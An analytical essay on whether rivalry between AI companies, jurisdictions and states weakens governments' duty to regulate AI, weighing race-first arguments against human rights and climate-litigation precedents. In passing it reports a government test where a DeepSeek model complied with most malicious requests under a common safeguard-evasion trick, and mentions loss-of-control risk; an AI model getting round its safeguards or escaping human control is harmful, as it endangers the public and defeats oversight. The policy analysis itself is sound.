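# Whether competitive pressure weakens governments' duties to regulate AI

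## The duty to regulate and the kinds of competition that press on it

Many governments want rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and many also want their own companies to lead in it. These aims conflicted publicly in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. A day later, President Donald Trump said he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

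Both sides accepted that AI needs some rules. They disagreed about what a close rival does to a government's duty to make them.

### The duty and its grounds

A government's duty to regulate AI is its obligation to make and enforce rules that protect people from serious harm by AI developers and users. The obligation can rest on law, morality or what citizens have asked for.

The legal basis for a duty to regulate AI is the commitments a state has already made. Many human rights treaties require a state to refrain from injuring people and also to take active steps to protect them from others, including private companies. Lawyers call this second duty a positive obligation, and they often judge a state's performance by due diligence, which means reasonable effort to prevent harm, without a guarantee of success. A state cannot drop such a commitment simply because keeping it has become expensive.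 It must use whatever flexibility the law allows or leave the treaty.

Governments have a moral duty to regulate AI because people need protection from harms they cannot avoid themselves. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained why AI produces many such harms. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot judge aviation software. Many of the people at risk never bought anything. When a court uses a biased tool to decide who stays in jail before trial, the bias harms the accused rather than the court. Future generations can neither refuse a product nor penalize its maker. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has less reason than the public to guard against the largest accidents. All of this holds whether or not China has a competing model, though a rival can affect how much harm a rule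 would prevent.

The political duty to regulate rests on public demand. AI became a major issue in the 2026 American elections, and Superville and Tang found voters of both parties alarmed about the farmland, water and electricity that data centers use. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of a need for "some guardrails, some safety measures", and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately. Voters' alarm about data centers is weaker support for safety rules than it may seem, because people who worry about their electricity bills are not necessarily asking for model testing. If voters came to prefer winning the AI race, they could also release their government from the political duty, but they could not waive the legal and moral claims of people who disagree or of people abroad.

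### Rules come in degrees

"Regulation" covers measures that differ greatly in what they demand, and disclosure is among the lightest. In an earlier essay from 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described disclosure laws that his company had supported in California, New York and Illinois. He wrote that developers should have to publish their safety procedures and test results and report critical incidents. He also proposed a stricter rule, under which outside experts would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

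By November 2026 he had gone further again. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added speed limits and pacing. The speed limits are meant to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Voluntary promises fall short of all these measures. They may change how companies behave, but a government that relies on them has not yet made a rule. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that provides for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

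These differences matter because each measure burdens a competitor differently. Disclosure takes staff time, mandatory testing can delay a release, a power to block can keep a product off the market, and a speed limit deliberately slows development. *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay on American policy from the period when GPT-4 was the leading model, judged that audits and reporting requirements would barely slow research. If that is right, an argument from competition could succeed against a speed limit but fail against disclosure. Someone who says that a country cannot regulate without falling behind therefore needs to specify which rules would have that effect.

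### Companies, jurisdictions and states

People in this debate tend to conflate three kinds of competition. AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff. Jurisdictions, meaning countries, regions or American states, compete to attract those companies. Countries also compete with each other for military or economic power.

Competition between companies is, if anything, a reason to regulate. Askell and colleagues argued that the first company to build a new kind of system may gain patents, scarce talent and customers who find it hard to switch. A company that cuts its spending on safety to move faster improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. The pharmaceutical industry also prizes speed, yet drug makers do not generally strip out safety testing. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation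 was that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies pay for their failures. A rule that binds every AI company in a country could have the same effect, since each could then spend on safety without falling behind its domestic rivals. The argument assumes that arriving first brings an advantage, but Askell and colleagues conceded that it may not, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

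Companies have trouble coordinating on safety by themselves. Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could do so. Trust is another problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unregulated race is dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company is currently winning it and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

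Competition between jurisdictions puts pressure on governments directly. AI companies can generally move easily, so strict rules in one country may send them to another, and governments may respond by lowering their standards one after another, in a race to the bottom. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Anthropic's 2025 warning to the US government that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but that warning was about electricity for data centers, not safety rules. The threat to leave is also much weaker where a rule covers every model sold in a market, wherever its maker is headquartered, because a company could escape the rule only by giving up its customers there.

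Competition between states is harder to deal with. Johnson warned that losing the American edge to China "would be a national security threat". A government can impose one rule on all the companies in its territory, which works for drug makers, but nobody can impose one on both the United States and China. A rule that gives no American company an advantage over another may still set all of them back relative to Chinese companies.

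Arguments about one kind of competition often rely on concerns about another. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for national law to preempt, or override, state laws, partly on security grounds. Abiri regards such appeals as strategic. He argues that companies want freedom from oversight and invoke rivalry with China to make the request sound patriotic. He may be right about the motive, but a self-interested warning can still be true. Judging whether it is requires working out which kind of competition a given rule would affect, and by how much.

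### Competitive pressure as a slope

"By how much" can be made fairly exact. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered a definition in the discussion of his essay *AI Governance* (2020). He proposed to think of competitive pressure as a slope. Write *p*(*x*, *y*) for an actor's chance of winning when it puts effort *x* into winning and its rival puts in effort *y*. The pressure on the actor is the rate at which *p* rises with *x* while *y* stays fixed:

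competitive pressure = ∂*p*/∂*x*

It is also how much the actor's chance of winning falls if the actor moves effort to something else, such as safety, while its rival does not.

Competitive pressure depends on how much a contestant's effort changes its chance of winning. Suppose a company moves a tenth of its researchers from building models to testing them. If its chance of finishing first drops from 50 percent to 40, the pressure is high. If the chance stays at 95 percent, there is hardly any pressure, however bitter the rivalry may feel. Pressure is absent in a lottery, where effort makes no difference, and for anyone too far ahead or behind for effort to matter. It can become high when the contestants are nearly even. As pressure rises, some contestants drop out, and those who remain put more into winning and less into everything else they value.

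Competing companies give up only some kinds of safety. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, so competition alone gives them a reason to make models reliable in that way. The pressure is to cut safety measures that don't help them compete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that competition always makes AI less safe, and argues that its effects on testing, safety margins and release dates have to be established case by case.

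The slope also explains an argument common in American policy debates. *Regulate or Compete?* asked whether the United States would be justified in leaving AI unregulated because China might otherwise take the lead. It answered no, partly because the American lead looked large enough to leave time for guardrails, even if they slowed innovation. That argument places the United States on the flat part of the curve, so it weakens as the lead narrows.

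### When holding back alone does not pay

Pressure of this kind often produces a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. For example, if everyone at a stadium stands, nobody sees better than if everyone had stayed seated, but a person who sits down alone sees nothing.

In the classic version, standing up is the better choice no matter what the others do. Askell and colleagues used a looser definition, in which each actor has reason to press on given what it expects the others to do. Under that definition, a government that races only because it expects its rival to race might stop if it could see that the rival had stopped, so inspections and credible promises could solve the problem.

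*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes races, in which competition undermines safety directly, from the failures of cooperation that often follow. A race can be fierce without creating a collective action problem, because the competitors may have no shared interest in slowing it. If one state values victory so highly that it would rather run the full risk than accept a safe draw, mutual restraint does not leave it better off, and there is no common gain to secure. Much of the dispute over AI depends on whether Washington and Beijing are in that position.

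A collective action problem does not always harm outsiders. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies involved, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. The public has a reason to want the problem solved when restraint by the competitors would also protect outsiders, as it would if they were cutting back on safety to compete.

### What pressure could do to a duty

Suppose that the pressure on a government is real and high. It could still affect the duty to regulate in four quite different ways.

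Competitive pressure might cancel the duty to regulate AI. A promise to drive a friend to the airport lapses when the airline calls off the flight. The duty to regulate would likewise lapse if rules could protect nobody, for instance because any dangerous model one country held back would appear in another just as soon and do the same damage.

Competitive pressure might outweigh the duty to regulate without removing it. A doctor who stops to treat a stranger may rightly miss lunch with a friend, but still owes the friend an apology. Supporters of what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" make this kind of argument. They accept some danger now in exchange for a lasting lead, which they could later use to set rules from a position of strength. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger, the value of the lead and how much a particular rule would slow the leader down.

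Competitive pressure might excuse a government's breach of its duty to regulate. An employee who keeps quiet about a locked fire exit because her boss has threatened to fire her does wrong, though most people would blame her less for it. A government that offers such an excuse concedes that it had a duty and broke it. Excuses are therefore a poor basis for policy, because pleading afterward that it had little choice does not give a government permission to plan the neglect in advance.

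Competition might instead change what the duty requires. A driver's duty to keep to a safe speed requires driving much more slowly in fog than on a clear day. Similarly, a government facing competition might owe its people cheaper rules, rules timed to match a rival's, or a serious attempt to negotiate common rules.

The word "weakens" can obscure these differences, and it also has two meanings. It can mean that competition leads governments to regulate less than they otherwise would, or that competition justifies their regulating less. China's rules on generative AI show why the distinction matters. The draft required every provider to obtain a license in advance. The final version of July 2023 dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri takes this as a sign that rivalry shapes Chinese rules, but notes that outsiders must infer Beijing's motives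 from public statements and successive drafts. A full record of those motives would show whether competition led China to drop the requirement, but judging whether China was right to drop it would also require knowing whom licensing would have protected and what they were owed.

This report considers four positions on whether competition justifies regulating AI less. The race-first position is that losing to a rival would do more harm than rules would prevent, so governments should regulate lightly until they have secured their lead. The legal position is that a state's commitments bind it whatever its rivals do, and that competition matters only where the law itself allows for it. The moral position is that people keep their claim to protection when a rival fails to act, though its proponents disagree about whether people keep all of that claim or only part. The joint-limits position is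 that competition turns a duty to act alone into a duty to seek restraints that rivals adopt together.

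## The case for putting the race first

The race-first position has shaped American policy since January 2025. Vice President JD Vance, Senator Ted Cruz, President Trump and David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser, have defended parts of it in speeches, hearings and social media posts. Their statements together form the argument that a government can best protect its people from AI by keeping their country ahead.

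### Why protection might require a lead

The argument begins with the belief that rivals will build powerful AI whatever the United States does. *Winning the AI Race* (2025) is the transcript of a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that Cruz chaired that May. He opened it by warning that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and is investing heavily in its use in manufacturing and defense. Sacks had made a similar point in January, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. He complained in a post, cited by Abiri, that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not." Even Amodei, who now wants to slow frontier AI development, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

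Sacks was wrong to suggest that China would leave its developers alone, since China's rules on generative AI had been in force since 2023. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that China will keep building AI. If it does, American restraint affects who has the most capable models, and perhaps when they arrive, but not whether they exist.

The next step in the argument is that a rival's dominance would harm citizens more than some extra risk of accidents would. Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* that AI will reflect the values of whichever nation wins, and that a Chinese victory would make it "a tool for global surveillance and control". Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that authoritarian regimes had already used stolen AI for spying, propaganda and military intelligence, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI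 Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

Anthropic explained the danger more fully in *2028* (2026), a policy paper whose conclusion is milder than Cruz's or Vance's. Authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits how far they can go. Capable AI could remove that limit by doing the work instead. Anthropic also pointed to its own model Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before the United States had anything comparable.

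Trump makes the comparison easier by treating the risk of a catastrophic accident as close to zero. Stanciuc reported that Trump, in Ireland in September 2026, said people calling for guardrails were "bringing up things that won't happen". At the United Nations later that month, he likened them to those who had warned of deaths from global warming, though he also said that "we have to be careful". Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, noted that his claim that climate change is a hoax is false, so the climate parallel does little to show that AI is safe.

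The argument can do without Trump's optimism. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a serious accident by *a* and raises the chance of a rival's dominance by *r*. Write *A* for the harm an accident would do and *D* for the harm of the rival's dominance. On these two counts alone, the rule does more harm than good if

*r* × *D* > *a* × *A*

Cruz and Vance talk mostly about *D*, but *r* matters just as much, and it differs from rule to rule. If a disclosure law doesn't affect the race, *r* is zero, and even a very large *D* is no reason to oppose the law.

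Race-first advocates also expect the leading country to be able to set the rules later. Abiri summarizes the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Sacks and two other officials signed, as "win first, tidy up later". According to the plan, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." On this view, countries that build on American chips, models and applications will adopt the standards that come with them.

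This step leaves open whether the winner would then address the risks. A country whose technology everyone uses can influence what that technology does, but it would still have to want safety rules. In Paris, Vance asked for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it. Neither he nor Cruz explained how large a lead would have to be before stricter rules could begin. Anthropic doubts that the race has an end point.

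Finally, the argument rests on the assumption that safety rules slow AI development. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Cruz pointed to the history of the internet. In the 1990s, Congress loosened telecommunications law and temporarily barred new internet taxes, while European countries, by his account, adopted a series of heavy-handed rules. The two economies were almost the same size in 1993, and he said the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. Citing a European Commission report, he also said that European companies receive 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups, a tenth of the American share.

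Cruz's history is weaker evidence than it looks, because he credited the growth gap to both technology and shale oil and gas, and light rules for the internet don't explain the oil and gas. He also went further than Vance, who objected to "excessive" regulation. Cruz attacked proposals for discrimination testing and government guidance documents, and said that America could not let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation. His position leaves hardly any room for a disclosure law, which Vance's could accommodate.

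Anyone who accepts these steps will conclude that protecting citizens now requires leading in AI. In his foreword to the White House plan, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In Ireland he conceded that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but nine days later he told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

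The strongest form of the race-first position is that governments must protect people from serious harm, and that a lead in AI would protect them better than rules would. This is largely a claim about cause and effect, so evidence could support or undermine it.

### What delay costs

Vance and the White House also point to AI's benefits, an argument that would apply even if China had no AI companies. In Paris, Vance compared AI to the steam engine and said he expected it to make doctors and nurses better at treating disease. He warned that overregulation would deter people from taking the risks needed for progress. The White House promised new drugs, new materials, new sources of energy and a higher standard of living.

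If a safety rule delays a good drug by a year, some patients whom the drug would have saved will die. Their government owes them protection too, but it can easily overlook them because nobody will ever know which patients they were. A fair judgment of the rule has to count them along with the people it protects.

The argument from benefits gives no reason to want an American lead, however. A cancer patient in Ohio gains from a new treatment whether its inventors work in Boston or Shanghai, as long as she can get it. The argument also counts against some rules much more than others. It is a strong objection to a slow approval process for medical software, but a ban on helping users make biological weapons would delay few cures.

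Rules may even bring some of the benefits sooner. The White House observed that hospitals and other large organizations were slow to adopt AI. It blamed complicated regulation and distrust of the technology, but also "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital that is unsure how to judge a diagnostic tool's safety may well buy it sooner once there is a safety standard.

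### Existing law instead of new rules

Race-first advocates would still hold AI companies to the law. They think existing law, with a few narrow additions, does much of what new safety rules would do.

Sacks made this case on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sacks told AI companies they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. A company that feared its own unreleased model therefore had a good reason to hold it back, and Sacks told companies to stop pretending they needed "anyone else's permission" to do so.

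Trump claimed that his administration already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. It had used some of that power in June 2026, when it blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar noted that the government had to rely on export-control law because the country has no safety law specific to AI. The episode is good evidence that the government can stop a model in an emergency, but export-control law does not specify in advance which tests a developer's models must pass.

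Cruz has favored narrow laws against particular harms. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he cited the Take It Down Act, which covers revenge pornography and sexual deepfakes, as a model of targeted legislation. A law like this affects developers only if their technology contributes to a harm that Congress has already identified, so it works less well against dangers that nobody has seen yet.

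The case also relies heavily on suspicion of the companies asking for rules. Vance said that when a dominant company requests safety regulation, politicians should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. Sacks accused Anthropic's Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, here by holding back newer competitors. Trump instead asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". These two objections conflict, because the same rule is unlikely to both secure Anthropic's position and bankrupt it. Vance's question is still a good one, but answering it requires examining how a proposed rule would affect small companies as well as large ones.

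Liability has a more basic weakness. Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent disasters too large for a company to pay for. The White House plan also called for a review of earlier investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to make sure they did not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". If the government enforces existing law less, that law becomes a weaker substitute for new rules.

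Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the race-first position. Its advocates say that a country cannot safely slow down alone, and Amodei says the same of a company. A defender of Sacks could point out that the United States would still lead China if Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI overtook it. But Anthropic's caution would then do little to protect the public from an equally dangerous OpenAI model.

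### Wanting both a lead and rules

Many people who want the United States to win the AI race don't think winning requires doing without rules. At Cruz's hearing, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said she was "all for winning". She also regretted that Congress had failed to pass several AI bills, including one on standards that she had written with a Republican colleague.

Anthropic develops this milder version in its paper. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mostly by making it harder for Chinese companies to catch up. It wants governments to tighten export controls on advanced chips, end chip smuggling, and stop what it calls distillation attacks, in which a company uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from a rival's model and trains its own model to imitate them.

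On this view, a comfortable lead would make it easier for democracies to regulate AI, because they would have time to set rules. Anthropic warned that in a neck-and-neck race companies would release models faster and with fewer precautions, and that governments "could become reluctant" to encourage responsible development "for fear of falling behind". A lead would also allow the pacing that Amodei proposed four months later, since a country with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety work and still be ahead.

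Anthropic argued that a Chinese lead would be less safe as well as less free. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the test results came from a government body. They are strong evidence of how easily people could misuse that model, but they show much less about whether Chinese developers could keep control of a more powerful one.

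The milder version keeps most of the race-first argument, including the fear of Chinese dominance and the hope that the leader will set the rules, but it doesn't require believing that safety rules slow development a great deal. It depends heavily on how Beijing would respond. Anthropic expects a large American lead to improve the prospects for cooperation on safety, but a government cut off from chips might race harder.

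### The argument as seen from Beijing

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a strategic contest. Abiri, who teaches law in China, quotes President Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology". Xi urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software but also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In 2018 he had ordered China to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

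Chinese diplomats add a complaint about fairness. At the UN Security Council in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing the progress of others. Later that year Wu Zhaohui, representing China at the British summit on AI safety, said that all countries had an "equal right" to develop and use AI. Unlike the American argument, this claim does not require China to win. It is an argument against limits that would preserve the United States' lead, but not by itself against limits that bind every country equally. Abiri reports, however, that Beijing resists any international framework that might contain its progress.

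The Chinese version of the argument also involves less deregulation at home, where Beijing has kept its strict controls on content. Even so, each government provides evidence for the other's argument. A speech in Beijing about commanding heights helps an American senator argue that China will never slow down, and an American plan for "unchallenged" dominance can help a Chinese official argue the same about the United States.

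### Three things that must be true

Abiri reduces the race-first argument to the claim that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve in the near term. He identifies three premises that the argument depends on and rejects all of them.

**The lead must last long enough to be used.** Governments give up safety rules now in return for an advantage they can use later. If rivals catch up within a few months, the advantage may be gone before anyone has used it, while the damage from an accident could be permanent. Supporters expect a lasting lead because frontier models need data centers that cost billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips from rivals, and customers find it expensive to switch once they have built a model into their business. Abiri concedes that even a one-year lead could be worth a sacrifice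 if it brought something decisive, such as a breakthrough in defense.

**The argument requires that rules slow developers significantly.** Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, meaning that developers would move substantially faster without the rules. Supporters argue that compliance takes money away from research, that reviews delay releases, and that investors and scientists move to countries with fewer rules. If regulating barely slowed a country down, it could keep its rules and still lead.

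**The country must end up more secure.** A lasting lead achieves this only if it prevents more harm than the missing rules allow. Supporters can appeal to an old idea in international relations, that a much stronger country deters attack and seldom needs to fight. A government has to weigh that benefit against the new dangers of hasty development. Criminals might misuse a poorly protected model, a rival might steal it, or its developers might lose control of it.

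The first two premises are hard to reconcile. If the race is close enough for a few weeks of testing to decide it, the winner's lead will probably be short, and a leader with a long lead has time for the testing. Both premises could be true if AI has a threshold beyond which the front-runner pulls away, for instance because its models begin to build much better successors. A few weeks could then decide a contest with lasting results. People who expect such a threshold have a much stronger case for racing than people who expect AI to improve and spread steadily, though many of the most serious worries about losing control of AI concern the same threshold.

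Only the full race-first argument depends on all three premises, so it fails if any one of them is false. If each premise had a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were true would be about 34 percent. The argument from benefits requires that rules cause delay, but not that a lead lasts. Anthropic's milder version requires a lead that lasts and makes the country safer, but not that rules cause much delay.

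A supporter could reasonably answer that a one-in-three chance of preventing Chinese dominance is worth acting on. But the same reasoning applies to AI accidents, so the supporter cannot dismiss a catastrophe merely because it is unlikely.

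## What the law says when a government pleads competition

A government that has joined a human rights treaty has promised to take reasonable steps to protect people's lives, so it is less free to weaken AI safety rules to gain a lead than people who put winning the AI race first suppose. It may weigh cost and the national interest when deciding which steps are reasonable, but courts have been much less willing to accept the argument that other countries are doing nothing.

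### The sources of a duty to regulate companies

More than 170 countries belong to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty whose Article 6 protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, interpreted that article in detail in *General comment No. 36* (2018). In their view, a state must adopt appropriate laws against all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies, and can break the treaty even if nobody dies. The state must exercise due diligence, but it need not take measures that "impose disproportionate burdens" on it.

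The committee extended the duty to companies whose activities at home directly and foreseeably affect lives abroad. Under that reading, a country that hosts an AI developer has a duty to foreigners as well as to its own citizens, whom race-first advocates usually have in mind. General comments guide courts and governments but do not bind them, and the United States has long rejected this reading, maintaining that the treaty protects only people on American territory.

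The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover all human rights. Under Principle 1, states must protect people from abuses by businesses, using policies, laws, regulations and courts. A state fails in this duty when it doesn't take appropriate steps to prevent the abuse or to investigate, punish and redress it. The principles do not make a state responsible for every abuse a company commits, and they create no new legal obligations.

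The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against the 46 member countries of the Council of Europe, has issued most of the binding judgments on such duties. A case about a rubbish tip is its leading precedent on dangerous industries.

### The test, step by step

In the early 1970s a municipal tip began operating at Ümraniye, in Istanbul, and a slum spread around it. In May 1991 experts working for a local court warned that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion. The methane exploded in April 1993. A man who had lost nine relatives took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which found in *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004) that Turkey had violated the right to life. According to the legal study *Asserting the Right to Life*, this was the first time anyone had won a right-to-life claim about industry at that court.

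The judges first asked whether there was a serious risk that the authorities could foresee. The experts' report had described the risk almost two years before the explosion. The judges then asked whether the authorities "knew or ought to have known" about the danger. Under that test, a government can't defend itself by choosing not to investigate. In this case, officials at several levels had received the report.

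The remaining question was whether the authorities had failed to take reasonable measures. Turkey argued that its existing projects in the area were already large and costly, and that clearing a whole slum at once would be inhumane. The judges accepted that they must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" and that local authorities have to set priorities. But Istanbul could have installed an effective system to extract the gas without spending an excessive share of public money.

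Turkey had safety regulations for rubbish tips, but the court still found its regulatory framework defective because the tip had opened and kept running in breach of technical standards and without coherent supervision. A state must have rules for licensing, operating and supervising a dangerous activity, and it must make them work. An AI disclosure law that no agency enforced would be open to the same criticism.

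No court appears to have applied this test to a frontier AI model, so its application to AI is an inference. Suppose a model could help criminals shut down hospital computers. The risk is foreseeable, because the UN Human Rights Committee already lists "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services among the disasters for which states should prepare. The United States would also find it hard to deny knowing about the risk, because it blocked two Anthropic models over similar fears in June 2026. The remaining issue would be whether the government had neglected a reasonable measure, such as mandatory testing before release.

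A claim about losing control of some future model would be harder to win. The experts in Istanbul had identified a particular site and explained how it could explode, whereas AI researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is and how it would happen. The tip was also a public facility. The court said the duty covers any activity, "whether public or not", but it held against Turkey that its authorities had set up the site themselves. A government that only allows a private company to build AI is less directly involved in the harm.

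A government can raise competition when a court asks which measures are reasonable. It may argue that a rule would place a disproportionate burden on the country by helping a rival overtake it, but to succeed it would have to make that argument about a particular rule. The Strasbourg judges considered the price of a gas-extraction system, and Turkey could not rely instead on the price of moving the entire slum. Similarly, a government that had refused to require outside testing would have to show the burden of testing, rather than the burden of stopping AI development altogether.

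### Competition as a defense

A government that has broken an international obligation might still try to escape responsibility by pleading necessity. Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, sets strict conditions for this plea. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community as a whole. The plea fails if the state helped to create the situation, or if the obligation itself rules the plea out.

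Hungary tried this defense after it abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube in 1989. It said the dams threatened drinking water and wildlife. In 1997 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, agreed that a country's environment can be an essential interest. But it rejected the defense because the dangers were uncertain, Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, and Hungary had helped cause the situation.

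A government that pleaded the AI race would face the same difficulties. It would have to show that a rival's dominance was imminent and that leaving AI companies unregulated was the only way to prevent it. Anthropic's proposal for tighter export controls suggests there are other ways. A country that has announced its intention to dominate AI may also have contributed to the race. Even if the plea succeeded, the obligation would apply in full again once the peril had passed.

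An emergency could give a government a stronger argument, but ordinary commercial or strategic rivalry falls far short of one. States may suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but never the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee has still accepted that such an emergency can affect how much a state must do to protect people. If a rival were using AI to attack the power grid, for example, a government could reasonably move its inspectors from routine audits to defending the grid.

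A rival's failure to meet its human rights duties generally does not release a government from its own. If one country seriously breaches a trade agreement, its partner may be able to suspend the agreement in response. But Article 60(5) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for provisions that protect people in "treaties of a humanitarian character", which lawyers generally take to include human rights treaties. These provisions exist for the benefit of individuals, so China's failure to protect people in Shanghai would not be a reason for people in Chicago to lose their protection.

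A government that has ratified a human rights treaty is bound by it even if a rival has not ratified it. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, while China has signed but never ratified it. China has ratified the companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which the United States has only signed.

In General Comment 24 (2017), on business activities, the UN committee that monitors the economic and social covenant objected to governments cutting corporate taxes solely to attract investors. It argued that this is inconsistent with the covenant because it encourages a race to the bottom and leaves every state with less money to fulfill people's rights. The same reasoning would fit a country that dropped AI safety rules to lure developers, but the passage concerns only taxes.

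Some trade agreements make a similar principle binding. In the labor and environment chapters (23 and 24) of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, the three governments agreed that it is inappropriate to encourage trade or investment by weakening protections in these fields. They also promised not to waive certain labor laws or weaken environmental laws for that purpose. The United States could break this promise by, for example, waiving federal pollution limits to draw Canadian investment into data centers.

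The promise does not extend to AI safety rules as such, and it covers only trade and investment among the three partners, not competition with China. A promise not to waive laws also doesn't require a government to pass them. Still, the clauses are evidence that governments can treat the wish to attract business as an improper reason for lowering protection, and can write that judgment into a treaty.

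### When others pollute too

Climate cases are the closest precedent for the AI debate, because governments in those cases also argued that one country's restraint achieves little while others carry on.

In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had pointed out that the country produced only a tiny share of the world's emissions. The court replied that each country must do its part, because otherwise nearly every state could excuse itself by pointing to others. It added that no reduction is negligible, since every ton of carbon dioxide uses up some of what the world can still safely emit.

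The Dutch government also made an argument familiar to AI companies, that strict limits would drive businesses to countries with looser ones. The appeal court in The Hague rejected this argument in 2018 because the government had not shown that businesses would leave. A government with better evidence might therefore succeed.

The Strasbourg court took up the same issue in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), a case that an association of older Swiss women brought over the danger of heat waves. Switzerland, too, argued that its emissions were small. The court held that a state's duty depends on its own capabilities rather than on what other states do or fail to do, and it found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and the association did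 not have to prove that Swiss action would have prevented it.

The International Court of Justice reached a compatible conclusion in its advisory opinion of July 23, 2025. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and an injured state may hold it responsible without pursuing every other polluter. The court based part of its answer on customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. It also emphasized a duty to cooperate. The opinion is not itself binding but carries great authority.

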